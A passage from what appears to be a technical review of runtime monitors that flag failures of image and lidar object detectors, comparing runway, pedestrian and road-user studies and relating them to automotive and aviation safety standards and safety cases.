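| Defocus blur, high | 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.384 | 0.130 / 0.154 |
| Fog, low | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.076 |
| Fog, high | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 |
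| Frosted blur, low | 0.272 | 0.052 / 0.144 | 0.049 / 0.092 |
| Frosted blur, high | 0.407 | 0.284 / 0.433 | 0.083 / 0.104 |
| Noise, low | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.114 |
| Noise, high | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 |

At the highest level of corruption, the out-of-distribution monitor removed the entire hazard from bright, defocused and noisy images by rejecting every one of them. Dario and colleagues accept this because such corruptions should be rare. But the monitor rejected nearly every image even at the lowest level of noise, where the detector was right on 68 per cent of images. It rejected only about 20 per cent of images with mild frosted blur, almost the same share as without any corruption.

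Under heavy noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor did worse than chance. It rejected 13 per cent of the images, and the detector was wrong on about a third of these, compared with 82 per cent of all the noisy images. This is probably because noise makes the detector miss the runway, so there is no detection for the monitor to check.

Runways also suit a label prior less well than they might seem to. The longest permitted distance is nearly 40 times the shortest, so the runway's size in the image varies greatly, and changes in pitch and roll shift its position. The size interval for a region would therefore have to be wide. With an overlap threshold of 0.7, many errors may be only slightly misplaced boxes, which would pass the monitor. An engineer who knows the runway's location could instead use the aircraft's position and attitude to calculate where the runway should appear. This check would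 be much tighter, but it would compare the camera with the navigation sensors and would not need training labels.

### Newer monitors that use other signals

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, predict whether a detector has missed a person anywhere in the image. They combine the internal features of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Two trained encoders turn these features into lists of 64 numbers, $e_d$ for the detector and $e_w$ for DINO, and the monitor measures how closely they point in the same direction:

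$s = \dfrac{e_d \cdot e_w}{\lVert e_d \rVert\,\lVert e_w \rVert}$

The encoders learn to give a high score to images in which the detector found everyone. The monitor rejects images that score below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the monitor rejects 5 per cent of the safe images in a validation set. The table shows the share of people that the detector found in the accepted images.

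| Method | Ordinary photographs | Average over six unusual styles |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Best competing method in each test | 69.1% | 32.8% |
| Knowledge-guided monitor | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the improvement is large, but it comes from rejecting images. The monitor does not find any of the people the detector missed. If the detector finds both people in one photograph and four of ten in another, rejecting the second raises the share of people found in accepted images from 50 to 100 per cent. The detector has still missed six people, so the system needs a safe response to the rejected image.

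The paper's conclusion also claims 85 per cent for unfamiliar kinds of image, which included sketches, paintings and tattoos, but its results contradict this. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs should trigger a warning by default, because two random lists of 64 numbers rarely point in the same direction. But in the tattoo images that the monitor accepted, the detector had found only 11.9 per cent of the people. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and the paper does not measure the delay this adds.

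*TRIM*, by Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), monitors a lidar detector by recording the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles of each channel of the detector's internal features. A small network uses these values from four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to predict whether the detector has missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead and up to 5.5 metres to either side. Such misses occurred in 15 per cent of the test frames.

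Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, the four-frame monitor raised false alarms on 76 per cent of the other frames, compared with 82 per cent for the single-frame monitor. In the runway study's terms, the four-frame monitor has a safety gain of about 0.14 and an availability cost of about 0.64 at this setting. At 80 per cent recall, the safety gain is 0.12 and the availability cost is 0.43. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and say it should not be the only safety mechanism. The final network takes 0.16 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, excluding feature extraction.

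A third monitor does not use the detector's internals. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learn readable rules from the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as contrast. Their method groups similar conditions around a typical example and predicts whether the detector is reliable in each group. It found ten groups in the driving images, two of them unreliable. The rules are fuzzy, so an image can belong to a group to varying degrees.

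The rules are easy to understand, but they caught few errors. The safety gain was 0.018, the availability cost 0.014 and the residual hazard 0.397, so the monitor found about 4 per cent of the images with a missed object. When Salvi and colleagues counted only misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car, the safety gain was zero. The test contained only about a dozen such cases, so this result is imprecise, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the monitor improves safety.

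The comparison with other monitors also fails the check on total hazard. With the same detector and images, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the sums are 0.41 for the fuzzy monitor, 0.40 for random alarms and 0.47 for a neural network.

None of these scores is comparable with the KITTI figures, such as the 87 per cent precision on real detections. Chen and colleagues checked individual alarms about boxes, class changes and lost objects, while the newer studies score whole images or frames and mostly count missed objects. The share of images counted as wrong also differs between studies, which changes the precision. A fair comparison would run the monitors on the same recordings with the same detector and the same response to an alarm.

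### Safety documents and the safety case

Dario and colleagues take their definition of operating conditions, which includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, from a 2024 concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They also cite EASA on the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and note that safety authorities recommend collecting training data that represent the specified conditions. The images in LARD, a public dataset, fall well short of that recommendation.

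ISO 21448 covers road vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

Salvi and colleagues show how evidence about a detector could enter such an argument. They wrote their operating conditions in the format of ISO 34503, using a mode that requires a monitor to detect when the vehicle leaves those conditions. They then estimated the risk of hitting a stopped car. Within the permitted conditions, they put the rate of missed objects at 0.23 per frame. They assumed one stopped car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 kilometres an hour and ten frames a second, so the car covers about 1.1 metres per frame. The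 chance of a dangerous miss in any one frame is then

$0.23 \times \dfrac{1.1}{500} \approx 0.0005$

If every such miss caused a crash, as they conservatively assume, the car would crash about every three minutes. But in the system they describe, the tracker loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash takes five more. If misses were independent, 14 in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion, but a detector that misses a car once will often miss it again in the next frame. The real risk is somewhere between these extremes, and finding it requires data on how long misses last. To count a monitor's contribution, the safety case would also need data on how often an alarm comes early enough in a run of misses for the car to stop.
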